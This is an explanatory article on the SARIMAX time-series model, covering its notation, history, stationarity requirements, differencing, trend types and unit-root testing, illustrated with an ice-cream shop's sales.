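# The SARIMAX model: its components, its need for stationarity and its interpretability

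## What the SARIMAX model is and the notation it uses

SARIMAX is a statistical model for forecasting a single series of regularly spaced observations, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity demand. It uses the series' own past, its seasonal pattern and outside variables that may affect it. The name is short for "seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous regressors", and each part stands for a group of terms in one linear equation. Forecasters often call the model interpretable because a person can read its coefficients one by one. Whether it is interpretable depends on what those coefficients mean, which requires some notation to explain.

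Suppose an ice-cream shop has six years of monthly sales figures and average temperatures, and at the end of April the owner wants a forecast for July. The autoregressive (AR) terms use recent sales to predict later sales. If spring sales were higher than usual, July sales probably will be too. The moving-average (MA) terms use recent shocks, which are the parts of past sales that the model failed to predict. For example, a street festival may bring in unexpected customers, and some of them may come back for a month or two. An MA term includes part of that shock in the forecasts for the following months and then drops it. Despite the name, it does not average the sales figures.

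"Integrated" (I) means that the model works with month-to-month changes in sales instead of their levels, which suits a shop whose sales have drifted upward for years. The software then adds up the forecast changes to get back to litres of ice cream, a step mathematicians call integration. The seasonal part (S) repeats all of this at a distance of one year, so the July forecast can use last July's sales, last July's shock and the change since last July. The exogenous regressor (X) is temperature, which the model uses but does not forecast, so the owner has to supply July's figure from elsewhere.

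### Series, lags and shocks

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at equal intervals. If the shop sold 410, 520 and 600 litres last May, June and July, those three numbers form a short time series. The notation y(t) stands for the value at step t. The forecast horizon is the number of steps from the last observation to the value being forecast, so a July forecast made at the end of April has a horizon of 3. A lag is the number of steps between two values of the same series. June's 520 is one lag behind July's 600, and the previous year's July value is twelve lags behind it.

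The backshift operator, B, moves a series back one step: By(t) = y(t−1). If y(t) is July's 600, then By(t) is 520 and B²y(t) is 410. With monthly data, B^12 y(t) is the value for the same month a year earlier. Powers of B add, as Florida State University's *Backshift Notation* sets out, so applying B and then B^12 goes back 13 months, and expressions in B multiply out like ordinary algebra. The common expression 1 − B gives y(t) − y(t−1), which for July is 600 − 520 = 80 litres. Some authors write L, for lag, instead of B.

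A shock, ε(t), is the part of an observation that the model could not predict from the past. If the forecast for July, made at the end of June, was 580 litres and the shop sold 600, July's shock was +20 litres. Forecasters cannot observe the shocks directly because they have to estimate the model's coefficients, so software reports residuals, which are estimates of the shocks.

The model assumes that shocks have mean zero, constant variance and no correlation over time. A series made only of such shocks is called white noise. Yule (1927), in *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, produced one by throwing four dice at a time, subtracting the expected total of 14 and dividing by 20, so that a total of 17 gave a shock of +0.15. Dice throws are independent, which is more than the definition requires. The online textbook chapter *Statistical Models* distinguishes weak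 white noise, whose values are only uncorrelated, from strong white noise, whose values are also independent and identically distributed. The model assumes only weak white noise, so large shocks may come in clusters as long as their signs are unpredictable.

Autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between a series and its own values k steps earlier. The series 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on has an autocorrelation of −1 at lag 1 and +1 at lag 2. White noise has an autocorrelation of zero at every lag, though a finite sample never shows exact zeros. With T observations of white noise, about 95% of the sample autocorrelations should fall within ±2/√T. For the 50 random draws plotted in the textbook section *White noise*, that range is about ±0.28.

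### The full equation

The model has two lines. The first splits the series into a part due to the outside variable and an error:

y(t) = βx(t) + n(t)

The second describes how that error behaves over time:

φ(B) Φ(B^s) (1 − B)^d (1 − B^s)^D n(t) = θ(B) Θ(B^s) ε(t)

The symbols are these:

- y(t) is the series to forecast, here sales in month t.
- x(t) is the exogenous regressor, here temperature, and β is its coefficient. With several outside variables, βx(t) stands for a sum in which each has its own β.
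- n(t) is the error, everything in sales that temperature does not account for.
- ε(t) is the shock.
- s is the number of steps in a seasonal cycle, 12 for monthly data and 4 for quarterly data.
- φ(B) = 1 − φ₁B − φ₂B² − …, ending at B^p, holds the autoregressive coefficients.
- Φ(B^s) = 1 − Φ₁B^s − …, ending at B^(Ps), holds the seasonal autoregressive coefficients.
- (1 − B)^d takes the change from the previous step, d times over, and (1 − B^s)^D takes the change from the same season one cycle earlier, D times over.
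- θ(B) = 1 + θ₁B + θ₂B² + …, ending at B^q, holds the moving-average coefficients.
- Θ(B^s) = 1 + Θ₁B^s + …, ending at B^(Qs), holds the seasonal moving-average coefficients.

If p is 1 and every other order is zero, the second line of the compact form reduces to (1 − φ₁B)n(t) = ε(t). Moving the lagged term to the right gives n(t) = φ₁n(t−1) + ε(t), so this month's error is φ₁ times last month's, plus a new shock.

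Statisticians call this model regression with SARIMA errors. The Python library statsmodels fits this form whenever the user supplies outside variables, although its documentation writes u(t) for n(t), ζ(t) for ε(t) and L for B. It can also include a constant or a time trend, but both are off by default. The equation above has no constant, and ice-cream sales are not centred on zero, so a model that takes no differences needs one. It can be added as a regressor that equals 1 in every month.

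Textbooks call both n(t) and ε(t) the "error", but only ε(t) is white noise, according to the University of New Mexico's *Dynamic regression*. The error n(t) may be strongly autocorrelated, and the second line of the model describes that autocorrelation. In an ordinary regression, n(t) and ε(t) are the same. The name SARIMAX is also easy to confuse with ARMAX, a different model in which x is added to an equation that already contains past values of y. Textbooks and software help files have not cleared up the confusion, according to Research tips' *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010).

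### Orders and special cases

Forecasters summarise a model by its orders, (p,d,q)(P,D,Q)s. The first bracket gives the number of ordinary autoregressive terms, differences and moving-average terms, the second gives the numbers of their seasonal counterparts, and s is the length of the seasonal cycle. Some texts, such as Penn State's *Seasonal Models*, put a multiplication sign between the brackets because the model multiplies the ordinary and seasonal polynomials together.

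For the ice-cream shop, a forecaster might try (1,0,1)(0,1,1)12. This specifies one autoregressive term, no ordinary difference and one moving-average term, then no seasonal autoregressive term, one seasonal difference and one seasonal moving-average term, with a cycle of twelve months. Written out, the error follows

(1 − φ₁B)(1 − B^12) n(t) = (1 + θ₁B)(1 + Θ₁B^12) ε(t)

The software then has five numbers to estimate: φ₁, θ₁, Θ₁, the temperature coefficient β and the variance of the shocks. The forecaster or an automatic search chooses the orders beforehand. These are whole numbers and usually small. Hyndman (2001) says in *ARIMA processes* that d is rarely more than 2 in practice, and that the aim is to find the simplest model that adequately describes the data.

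Setting orders to zero, or leaving out x, gives simpler models, most of which are older than SARIMAX and still used under their own names.

| Model | Orders that may exceed zero | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AR | p | y(t) = φ₁y(t−1) + ε(t) |
| MA | q | y(t) = ε(t) + θ₁ε(t−1) |
| ARMA | p, q | y(t) = φ₁y(t−1) + ε(t) + θ₁ε(t−1) |
| ARIMA | p, d, q | (1 − φ₁B)(1 − B)y(t) = (1 + θ₁B)ε(t) |
| SARIMA | p, d, q, P, D, Q | (1 − φ₁B)(1 − B^12)y(t) = (1 + θ₁B)(1 + Θ₁B^12)ε(t) |
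| Ordinary regression | none, but x stays in | y(t) = βx(t) + ε(t) |

With no regressor and every order at zero, the model reduces to white noise. ARIMA(0,1,0) is the random walk, y(t) = y(t−1) + ε(t), so the best forecast for next month is this month's value.

### The sign of the moving-average coefficients

Software packages and textbooks use different signs in θ(B). *Notation for ARIMA Models*, in the manual for the SAS statistics software, defines it as 1 − θ₁B − θ₂B² − …. Lancaster University's *Linear models for stationary time series* and Makridakis and Hibon's (1997) *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* also use minus signs. Hyndman and the New Mexico slides use plus signs. The choice doesn't change the model or its forecasts, but it reverses the sign of every moving-average coefficient in the printed output.

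Simple exponential smoothing shows how these different sign conventions can mislead. This method forecasts with an average of all past values, using weights that shrink by a constant factor, and α is the weight on the latest value. The textbook chapter *ARIMA Models* shows that it gives the same forecasts as ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ₁ = α − 1. If α is 0.3, a plus-sign package reports a coefficient of −0.7, while SAS reports +0.7 for the same model. A reader who compares the two outputs without checking the manuals could conclude that shocks push sales in opposite directions in the two models.

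All formulas here use plus signs for moving-average terms. The signs of autoregressive coefficients are less confusing, because SAS and the New Mexico slides both write φ(B) with minus signs. In both, a positive φ₁ means that a high value tends to follow a high value.

### Where the model came from

The autoregressive part dates from 1927, when the British statistician George Udny Yule published a study of sunspots. Yule compared the sunspot record to the motion of a pendulum that boys pelt with peas. Each hit changes the later motion, so the swings stay smooth but vary in height and timing. Earlier analysts had tended to treat such records as a regular cycle with random errors added. Yule first fitted an equation that assumed an undamped swing, then dropped that restriction and regressed each year's sunspot number from 1749 to 1924 on the numbers for the two years before. The result was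 what is now called an AR(2) model, with coefficients of 1.34254 and −0.65504. Its disturbances had a standard deviation of 15.41 points, against 34.66 for the series. The moving-average part came from Moscow in the same year, in a Russian paper by Slutzky (often spelled Slutsky). The revised English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937), took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery loan and added them up ten at a time. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so the autocorrelation is 0.9 at lag 1, 0.8 at lag 2 and zero from lag 10 onward, and the sums rise and fall in waves although the digits are random. Slutzky plotted a stretch of these sums beside an index of English business cycles for 1855 to 1877. Makridakis and Hibon date the two ideas to 1926 and 1937, but the Royal Society received Yule's paper in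 December 1926 and published it in April 1927, and 1937 is the date of Slutzky's English version.

Makridakis and Hibon credit the Swedish statistician Herman Wold with combining the autoregressive and moving-average parts in 1938 and showing that ARMA models can represent a large class of stationary series, those whose mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. Other accounts credit the general ARMA model to Peter Whittle, who wrote his doctoral thesis, *Hypothesis Testing in Time Series Analysis* (1951), under Wold at Uppsala. Stockholm University's *A brief history of time series analysis* reports that Wold could not derive a likelihood function, which measures how well given coefficients fit the data, and dates the solution to 1970. But according to the National Academies' memorial tribute, *Peter Whittle*, his thesis and the four papers that followed it essentially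 solved the problem for long stationary series, though few people appreciated the work at the time. Practical use also had to wait for computers, which Makridakis and Hibon say became capable and affordable enough only in the mid-1960s. In 1970, George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*. They contributed a working procedure, with computer programs, for using the autoregressive and moving-average parts that others had invented. The forecaster transforms and differences the series until it looks stationary, uses its autocorrelations to choose candidate orders, estimates the coefficients, and checks that the residuals are white noise. If they are not, the forecaster tries other orders. Many people still call ARIMA models Box–Jenkins models.

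## Stationarity and why the model depends on it

The Box–Jenkins procedure begins by making the series look stationary, and the later steps depend on the result being stationary. A stationary series can still vary a lot, but the statistical pattern of its variation stays constant, so one stretch of the record looks much like any other.

### Strict and weak stationarity

A series is strictly stationary if, for any times t₁, …, t_k and any shift h, the values y(t₁), …, y(t_k) have the same joint distribution as y(t₁+h), …, y(t_k+h). For the ice-cream shop, the probability of selling over 500 litres in two consecutive months would have to be the same in every year and season, as would every other probability involving any number of months.

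Weak stationarity restricts only the mean, the variance and the covariances. The online textbook chapter *Time Series Analysis* gives three conditions:

- The mean of y(t) is the same number μ at every t.
- The variance of y(t) is the same finite number γ₀ at every t.
- The covariance of y(t) and y(t−h) is a number γ_h that depends on the lag h but not on t.

Dividing γ_h by γ₀ gives the autocorrelation at lag h.

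SARIMAX relies on weak stationarity because its forecasts are linear combinations of past values, and the best weights depend only on means and covariances. A strictly stationary series with finite variance is always weakly stationary, but a weakly stationary series may not be strictly stationary. Suppose monthly shocks are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability in odd months and a draw from a standard normal distribution in even months. The distribution changes every month, but the mean is always 0, the variance is always 1 and the shocks are uncorrelated, so the model can treat them as white noise.

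### The argument for requiring it

The case for stationarity has four steps:

1. The forecaster sees only one history of the series.
2. Averages over that history must therefore stand in for averages over all the histories that could have happened.
3. They can do this only if the quantities being averaged stay fixed and the dependence between distant observations fades.
4. If those quantities also stay fixed after the data end, coefficients estimated from the past apply to the future.

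*Statistical Models* points out that a time series is usually a single realisation, whereas most statistical estimates use repeated independent measurements. The shop, for example, had only one July last year. To estimate the expected sales for that month, the owner would ideally rerun it many times with different weather and festivals and average the results, but the only other data available are from other months.

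Those other months help if they share the same mean. If expected sales rose steadily from 300 to 600 litres over six years, the average of the record would be about 450 litres, which is 150 too low for next month. More data would not fix this. *A Simple Non-Stationary Mean Ergodic Theorem* (Shalizi, 2022) proves that averages over time can converge even without stationarity, as long as the covariances are small enough in total. But they converge to the average of the changing means. Under stationarity every month has the same mean, so the average estimates the mean the forecaster needs.

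A fixed mean is still not enough. In *The World's Simplest Ergodic Theorem* (2010), an earlier blog post on the same proof, Shalizi describes a series whose first value is random and whose later values are all copies of it. This series is stationary, but a thousand observations contain no more information than one. Shalizi compares it to checking a newspaper story by reading another copy of the same paper. To rule out such cases, the proof requires the covariances to have a finite total over all lags, ignoring their signs. If v is the variance of the series, that total can be written as vK, where K is called the correlation time. The variance of an average of T observations is then at most

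(v/T)(1 + 2K)

which shrinks to zero as T grows. For estimating the mean, T dependent observations are worth about T/(1 + 2K) independent ones. If the shop's autocorrelations are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, they add up to 1, and 72 months of sales are worth 24 independent months. If they start at 0.9 and shrink by a tenth at each lag, K is 9 and the same 72 months are worth fewer than four. Shalizi applied the formula to 252 quarters of US GDP growth with the trend removed. The correlation time was just over ten quarters, which left 11 or 12 effective observations.

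An estimated autocovariance is also an average over time, of products of values h steps apart. The same reasoning applies to it if those products have a fixed mean and the dependence between them fades as the time between them grows. The model's coefficients follow from the autocovariances. With one autoregressive term, for example, φ₁ equals the autocorrelation at lag 1, so if that autocorrelation is 0.5 in every year, φ₁ is too. Past data cannot prove that this will continue, so extending the pattern from six steady years to the seventh requires assuming that the shop will keep behaving the same way.

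### Wold's decomposition

Stationarity also helps to justify the form of the equation. Wold proved that any weakly stationary series with mean zero can be written as

y(t) = ε(t) + d₁ε(t−1) + d₂ε(t−2) + … + η(t)

The shocks ε(t) are white noise, and the weights d₁, d₂ and so on are fixed numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The last part, η(t), is uncorrelated with the shocks, and a linear formula can predict it exactly from past values of the series.

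Christiano, in *Wold Representation Theorem*, sketches a proof that builds these pieces one at a time. He first forecasts y(t) from its entire past with the best linear formula and calls the forecast error ε(t). This error is uncorrelated with the past, including earlier errors, so the errors form white noise. He then regresses y(t) on the current and past errors to get the weights. These terms account for a variance of σ²(1 + d₁² + d₂² + …), where σ² is the variance of the errors, and this total cannot exceed the variance of y(t). Stationarity makes the variance of y(t) finite and constant, so the squared weights must have a finite sum. The part of y(t) that the regression does not explain is η(t).

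The proof does not assume that a linear mechanism produced the series. Triacca, in *The Wold Decomposition Theorem*, gives this generality as one reason ARMA models are popular. But nobody can estimate infinitely many weights from six years of data. An ARMA model generates them all from a few coefficients, which Christiano says brings two restrictions. The model has no η(t), and its weights eventually shrink at a geometric rate, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25. Wold's theorem also allows weights such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, although the sum of their squares is finite. Economists have reported this kind of long memory in price indices and exchange-rate volatility. The theorem guarantees only that linear formulas cannot predict the shocks, so a nonlinear method might still predict part of them.

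### Some hard cases

Stationarity is easy to misjudge by eye. The table applies the weak definition to six series, where σ² is again the variance of the shocks.

| Series | Mean | Variance | Stationary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0 | σ² | Yes |
| Random walk starting at 0 | 0 | tσ² | No |
| Straight line plus white noise, a + bt + ε(t) | a + bt | σ² | No |
| Sine wave of height A with random phase | 0 | A²/2 | Yes |
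| Shocks that are larger every summer | 0 | Depends on the month | No |
| Shocks that are larger after large shocks (GARCH) | 0 | Constant in the long run | Yes, if the effect fades |

A random walk has a constant mean but is not stationary, because its variance grows over time. Its value at step t is the sum of t uncorrelated shocks, each with variance σ², so its variance is tσ². If each monthly shock has a standard deviation of 20 litres, the series has a standard deviation of 40 litres after four months and 120 after three years. Every shock stays in the sum at full weight forever, which is what it means for a series to have a unit root. On a chart, random walks show long apparent trends and sudden changes of direction, as described in *ARIMA Models*.

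A random walk with drift is hard to tell apart from a straight line plus noise. MathWorks' *Unit Root Nonstationarity* simulates two series that both rise by 0.2 per step on average, with shocks of variance 1. One keeps 90% of its previous deviation from a straight line, so its standard deviation around the line levels off at about 2.3. The other is a random walk with an extra 0.2 added at each step, and its standard deviation around the same line reaches about 32 after 1,000 steps. Forecasts for the two therefore need very different prediction intervals.

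Conversely, the sine wave looks seasonal but is stationary. Let y(t) = A cos(2πt/12 + U), where U is equally likely to be any angle. Some possible histories peak in January and others in July, so every month has the same mean across histories. The covariance at lag h is (A²/2)cos(2πh/12), which does not depend on t. A forecaster who knows that the cycle lasts twelve months can work out the rest of the wave from two successive observations, so all of it belongs in Wold's η(t). Ice-cream sales peak in summer in every possible history, so their July mean is higher than their January mean and they are non-stationary. The forecaster cannot tell from a single history whether the timing of the peak was random, and so has to know something about the cause. *ARIMA Models* treats a long record of Canadian lynx furs as stationary for a similar reason. The lynx population crashes when it outgrows its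 food supply and later recovers, but at irregular intervals, so nobody can say far in advance which years will be peaks.

A series whose variance changes over time may or may not be stationary. If the shop's shocks have a standard deviation of 30 litres every summer and 10 every winter, the variance depends on the calendar and the series is not stationary. In a GARCH model (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which analysts often use for share returns, the variance depends on recent shocks. *Time Series Analysis* gives an example in which the next variance is a small constant plus 0.08 times the last squared shock and 0.9 times the last variance. The two weights add up to 0.98, which is below 1, so the variance keeps returning to the same long-run level and the series is stationary. SARIMAX can still forecast the mean of such a series, but its prediction intervals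 will be too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones.

### Spurious regression

Ignoring non-stationarity can make unrelated series appear related. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, regressed one walk in each pair on the other, and tested at the 5% level whether the slope was zero. Because the walks were independent, the test should have indicated a relationship in about 5 of the 100 pairs, but it did so in about three-quarters of them. The t ratio, which is the estimated slope divided by its standard error, had an average size of 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8. Keeping false findings down to 5% would have required a t-ratio threshold of about 11.2 instead of the usual 2.

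Their larger experiment used up to five unrelated regressors and repeated the test on the step-to-step changes. These are the percentages of runs in which the test wrongly found a relationship:

| Unrelated regressors | Random walks | Their changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 6% |

A random walk tends to wander in one direction for long stretches. Over 50 steps, two random walks will often have moved together or in opposite directions, which shows up in the regression as a relationship. The usual standard error assumes 50 independent pieces of evidence, but the residuals are almost as persistent as the series. Phillips (1986) proved in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics* that the t ratio grows without limit as the sample gets longer, so a longer record makes the problem worse.

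Granger and Newbold also gave a real example, a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on income) for 1947 to 1962. Its adjusted R² was 0.99, which suggests an almost perfect fit. The same regression on yearly changes had an adjusted R² of −0.03, which indicates no fit.

They recommended using the changes in a series when it is highly autocorrelated, but warned that this would not always solve the problem. When they replaced the random walks with ARIMA(0,1,1) series, whose changes are still autocorrelated, tests on the changes gave false findings in 7% to 13% of runs. SARIMAX can deal with both problems, since differencing removes the unit root and a moving-average term describes the remaining autocorrelation.

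### What has to be stationary

SARIMAX can handle sales that grow every year or peak every summer, because the raw data do not have to be stationary. The stationarity that textbooks require for ARMA models applies here to the error after differencing, (1 − B)^d (1 − B^s)^D n(t). SAS's *ARIMA Procedure* likewise places the condition on the noise series.

Regressors can account for some of the non-stationarity. Sales and temperature both peak in summer, so neither is stationary. But if temperature explains the whole summer peak in sales, the error n(t) may be stationary. *Multivariate linear regression with ARMA errors* explains that the response in such a regression therefore need not be stationary. SAS suggests using explanatory variables instead of differencing when a trend or seasonal pattern is very regular.

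If n(t) still drifts upward, say because the shop is slowly becoming better known, the model can difference it:

(1 − B)y(t) = β(1 − B)x(t) + (1 − B)n(t)

Differencing the error is thus equivalent to differencing both sales and temperature, as Research tips points out, and β still means litres per degree. The forecaster has to difference both series before estimating β. Leaving a unit root in the error risks the same false findings that Granger and Newbold's regressions produced.

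### When the series is only roughly stationary

No real series is exactly stationary; shops gain rivals, for example, and customers change their habits. Shalizi calls the assumption "absurd" for economic fluctuations, although the GDP calculation above relies on it. According to Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*, most statistical forecasting methods assume only that transformations can make a series approximately stationary. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on how far the mean and autocovariances move over the record and the forecast horizon. If the shop's mean falls by half a litre a month, the average of a six-year record is about 18 litres above the mean at the end of the record, which is less than a typical shock of 20 litres.

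Larger changes cause larger forecast errors. Suppose expected sales were 500 litres a month for five years, until a rival opened next door and cut them to 400. A year later, the average over all six years is 483 litres. The long-range forecasts of a model without differencing will move towards that figure, so they will be too high, by up to 83 litres.

The coefficients can also describe no period correctly. If φ₁ was 0.9 in the first half of a long record and 0.1 in the second, with equally large shocks in both, a single estimate would be about 0.77. It is closer to 0.9 because a more persistent series varies more, which gives the first half more weight. The owner would then expect the effect of a street festival to last for months when it now disappears almost at once. Prediction intervals can also become too narrow: if the standard deviation of normally distributed shocks doubles after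 the model is fitted, a 95% interval for the next month will contain only about 67% of outcomes.

Using only recent data reduces these errors, but it leaves fewer observations for estimating the coefficients. The difficulty is greatest for series with trends. Phillips argues in *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics* that these are harder to model than stationary series. Forecasters often use adaptive methods that keep adjusting the model as new data arrive.

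## Differencing: removing trends and deciding how often

When a series has a trend that no outside variable explains, SARIMAX removes it by differencing, which means applying 1 − B to the series d times. The table shows a shop whose sales grow by 10 litres every month and another whose growth speeds up.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 400 | 410 | 420 | 430 | 440 |
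| First difference | | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accelerating growth | 400 | 402 | 408 | 418 | 432 |
| First difference | | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Second difference | | | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One difference turns a straight line into a constant. A quadratic curve needs two, because its first difference is still a straight line. Each difference lowers the highest power of t by one, since (1 − B)t = 1 and (1 − B)t² = 2t − 1. The second difference is the change in the change, y(t) − 2y(t−1) + y(t−2), not the change over two months. Each difference also removes one observation from the start of the record.

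The model then forecasts changes, and the software adds them to the last observed value. If the first shop sold 440 litres this month and the forecast changes are 10, 12 and 8, the sales forecasts are 450, 462 and 470. With d = 2, the software sums twice. The second shop's last change was 14, so two further second differences of 4 give changes of 18 and 22, and sales of 450 and 472. This summing is the "integrated" in the model's name, and it also carries errors forward. If next month's change is 30 instead of the forecast 10, every later forecast starts 20 litres too low.

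### What a constant means

A constant c in the differenced equation has a different meaning at each value of d. For a model without autoregressive terms, the meanings are:

| d | What c measures | Long-range forecasts with c | Long-range forecasts without c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mean level | Return to the mean | Return to zero |
| 1 | Average change per step | Straight line with slope c | Level off |
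| 2 | Average change in the change | Quadratic curve | Straight line, with a slope based on recent changes |

At d = 1 the constant is the drift, and a positive value makes the series tend upward, as *Stationarity and differencing* explains. At d = 2 a constant is risky, so forecasters usually leave it out. Even a constant of 1 litre per month adds 300 litres to the forecast for two years ahead.

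When the model has autoregressive terms, the average is c/(1 − φ₁ − φ₂ − …) rather than the constant c. For example, if φ₁ is 0.5, with no other autoregressive terms, and mean sales are 500 litres, c is 250. Some packages print c and others print the mean.

A regressor that equals 1 in every month can supply the constant only when d = 0, because differencing turns it into zeros. When d = 1, the forecaster needs the time index t as the regressor, since it rises by 1 each month and differencing turns it into a constant 1.

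### Logarithms for growing variance

Differencing stabilises the mean of a series but not its variance. If sales swing by 10% around their trend, the swings are 30 litres when the shop sells 300 and 60 litres when it sells 600, so the differences also grow with sales. Taking logarithms makes equal percentage changes the same size. For example, log 330 − log 300 and log 660 − log 600 are both 0.095. A difference of logarithms is therefore roughly a percentage growth rate. The logarithm has to come before differencing, because differences can be negative and negative numbers have no logarithm.

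Makridakis and Hibon found that logarithms and similar transformations slightly improved forecasts of real business and economic series, but the improvement was statistically significant only 18 steps ahead. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts*, tested such transformations on artificial series, using the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). This is the average size of the forecast errors divided by that of a naive rule on the past data, so lower is better. Taking logarithms of every series raised the average MASE from 1.98 to 2.23, and brought no gain even on the series with changing variance. But MASE measures only the accuracy of the central forecast, and a steady variance matters most for prediction intervals, which would otherwise be too wide early in the record and too narrow at the end.

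### Fixed and stochastic trends

Two series can rise at the same average rate and still need different treatment. Both fit the equation

y(t) = a + bt + n(t)

If n(t) is stationary, sales return to a fixed trend line after every shock, and subtracting a fitted line is enough to make the series stationary. If n(t) has a unit root, the trend is stochastic and accumulates shocks, so a street festival that lifts sales by 20 litres raises the whole future path. Subtracting a fitted line would leave the unit root in place, so the series needs differencing instead.

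The course notes *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models* derive the effect on prediction intervals for the simplest case, with known coefficients. If the series is a fixed line plus white noise, the forecast error h steps ahead is a single shock, with variance σ². For a random walk with drift, it is the sum of h shocks, with variance hσ². If the shocks have a standard deviation of 20 litres, the 95% interval around the fixed line is ±39 litres at every horizon. For the random walk, it widens from ±39 litres one month ahead to ±136 litres a year ahead.

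The textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both models to annual international visitors to Australia from 1980 to 2010, and the two models give almost the same growth rate. The interval widths below are calculated from the printed coefficients, which are treated as exact.

| | Fixed trend | Stochastic trend |
|---|---|---|
| Model for n(t) | AR(2) | ARIMA(0,1,1) |
| Growth per year | 0.171 million | 0.173 million |
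| Standard error of growth | 0.009 million | 0.039 million |
| 95% interval, 1 year ahead | ±0.34 million | ±0.36 million |
| 95% interval, 5 years ahead | ±0.61 million | ±1.00 million |
| 95% interval, 10 years ahead | ±0.62 million | ±1.45 million |

The fixed-trend intervals stop widening after about five years, because by then the effect of today's shocks has faded. In the stochastic model, each extra year adds the same amount to the forecast variance. Uncertainty about growth further increases the difference between the two models' intervals, since an error of one standard error in the estimated yearly growth adds up over ten years to about 0.09 million visitors in the fixed model and 0.39 million in the stochastic one.

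The textbook recommends the stochastic trend as the safer choice, especially at long horizons. Growth never changes under a fixed line, whereas in the stochastic model 0.173 million is only the historical average. According to the course notes, most economists find fixed-trend intervals too narrow in practice. But if visitor numbers do return to a line, the stochastic model's ten-year interval is more than twice as wide as necessary.

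### Testing for a unit root

Forecasters often use statistical tests to decide whether to difference. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test fits the regression

(1 − B)y(t) = a + bt + λy(t−1) + lagged changes + ε(t)

If λ is negative, a series above its trend line tends to fall back toward it at the next step. If λ is zero, the current level has no effect on the next change, so the series has no tendency to return to the line and has a unit root. With one autoregressive term, λ equals φ₁ − 1. The lagged changes account for short-run autocorrelation, which would otherwise distort the test.

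The null hypothesis is that λ = 0, and it is rejected only if the data give strong evidence against it. The test statistic is the estimate of λ divided by its standard error, but under a unit root it does not follow the usual t distribution. For a regression with 300 observations and no trend term, statsmodels' *Stationarity and detrending (ADF/KPSS)* gives a 5% critical value of −2.87, whereas an ordinary one-sided t test would use about −1.65.

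The KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, has the opposite null hypothesis. It treats the series as the sum of a random walk, a fixed trend and a stationary part. According to MathWorks, the null hypothesis is that the random walk's shocks have zero variance, which leaves only the fixed trend and the stationary part. A large test statistic is evidence of a unit root.

Using both tests gives four possible results:

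| ADF: unit root | KPSS: stationarity | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Not rejected | Stationary, perhaps around a line; no difference needed |
| Not rejected | Rejected | Unit root; difference, then test again |
| Not rejected | Not rejected | Too little evidence to decide |
| Rejected | Rejected | Neither description fits; look for a break or long memory |

statsmodels reads the last two rows more firmly. If neither test rejects, it calls the series trend-stationary and recommends removing the trend. If both reject, it recommends differencing. But a short record can easily produce two non-rejections whatever the truth is, and the second recommendation means differencing a series after a test has rejected the unit root. The forecaster also has to match the test to the series. The versions without a trend term compare a unit root with a constant mean, so they often lead to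 differencing when the series only follows a fixed line.

The tutorial tests the yearly sunspot numbers from 1700 to 2008, a longer version of the record to which Yule fitted a stationary model. The ADF statistic is −2.84, just above the critical value of −2.87, with a p-value of 0.053. The KPSS statistic is 0.67, above its critical value of 0.463. Both results point to a unit root, although the tutorial later describes the series as trend-stationary. A slightly lower ADF statistic would have moved the sunspots to the table's last row.

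Software can automate the choice of d. *Number of differences required for a stationary series*, by Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild, documents an R function that by default applies the KPSS test at the 5% level and differences the series until it passes, up to twice. The function handles only ordinary differences; seasonal ones have their own tests. Users can switch to the ADF test, whose null hypothesis is that the series is non-stationary, the reverse of the KPSS null. On a short, ambiguous series, KPSS may therefore return d = 0 and ADF d = 1.

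### Near unit roots and structural breaks

Both tests are unreliable when a series is stationary but very persistent. If φ₁ is 0.97, a shock takes about 23 months to lose half its size, so a six-year record covers only about three half-lives. Over that span the series looks much like a random walk, and the ADF test will usually fail to reject a unit root even though the series has none.

This matters less for forecasting than it might seem. In *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, Diebold and Kilian (1999) simulated series that fluctuated around a straight line, with φ₁ between 0.5 and 1. They compared three strategies: always difference, never difference, and difference unless a Dickey–Fuller test rejects a unit root. Each comparison used 20,000 series. The series had 25 to 1,000 observations, and the forecasts extended up to 100 steps ahead.

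Differencing often gave better forecasts for short samples of persistent series, even though the series had no unit root. The undifferenced model has to estimate φ₁, and in short samples that estimate tends to be too low. Occasionally it is above 1, which makes the forecasts diverge. Differencing avoids both problems by fixing the coefficient at 1.

In long records, unnecessary differencing roughly doubled the mean squared error at distant horizons when φ₁ was 0.9. A well-estimated model in levels forecasts the trend line, so its error is the future deviation from that line, with some variance V. A differenced model forecasts from the last observation, so its error also includes that observation's deviation from the line. At long horizons the two deviations are almost uncorrelated, and their variances add to about 2V.

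In Diebold and Kilian's simulations, testing for a unit root before deciding whether to difference gave forecasts at least about as accurate as always differencing under nearly all conditions. The test tends to miss a stationary series when φ₁ is close to 1 or the record is short, but differencing does little harm in those cases. Testing improved on never differencing less consistently. For quarterly data with 80 to 200 observations, it was more accurate when φ₁ was at least 0.97 but less accurate at 0.9. The simulated series had only one autoregressive term and no breaks, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to other series.

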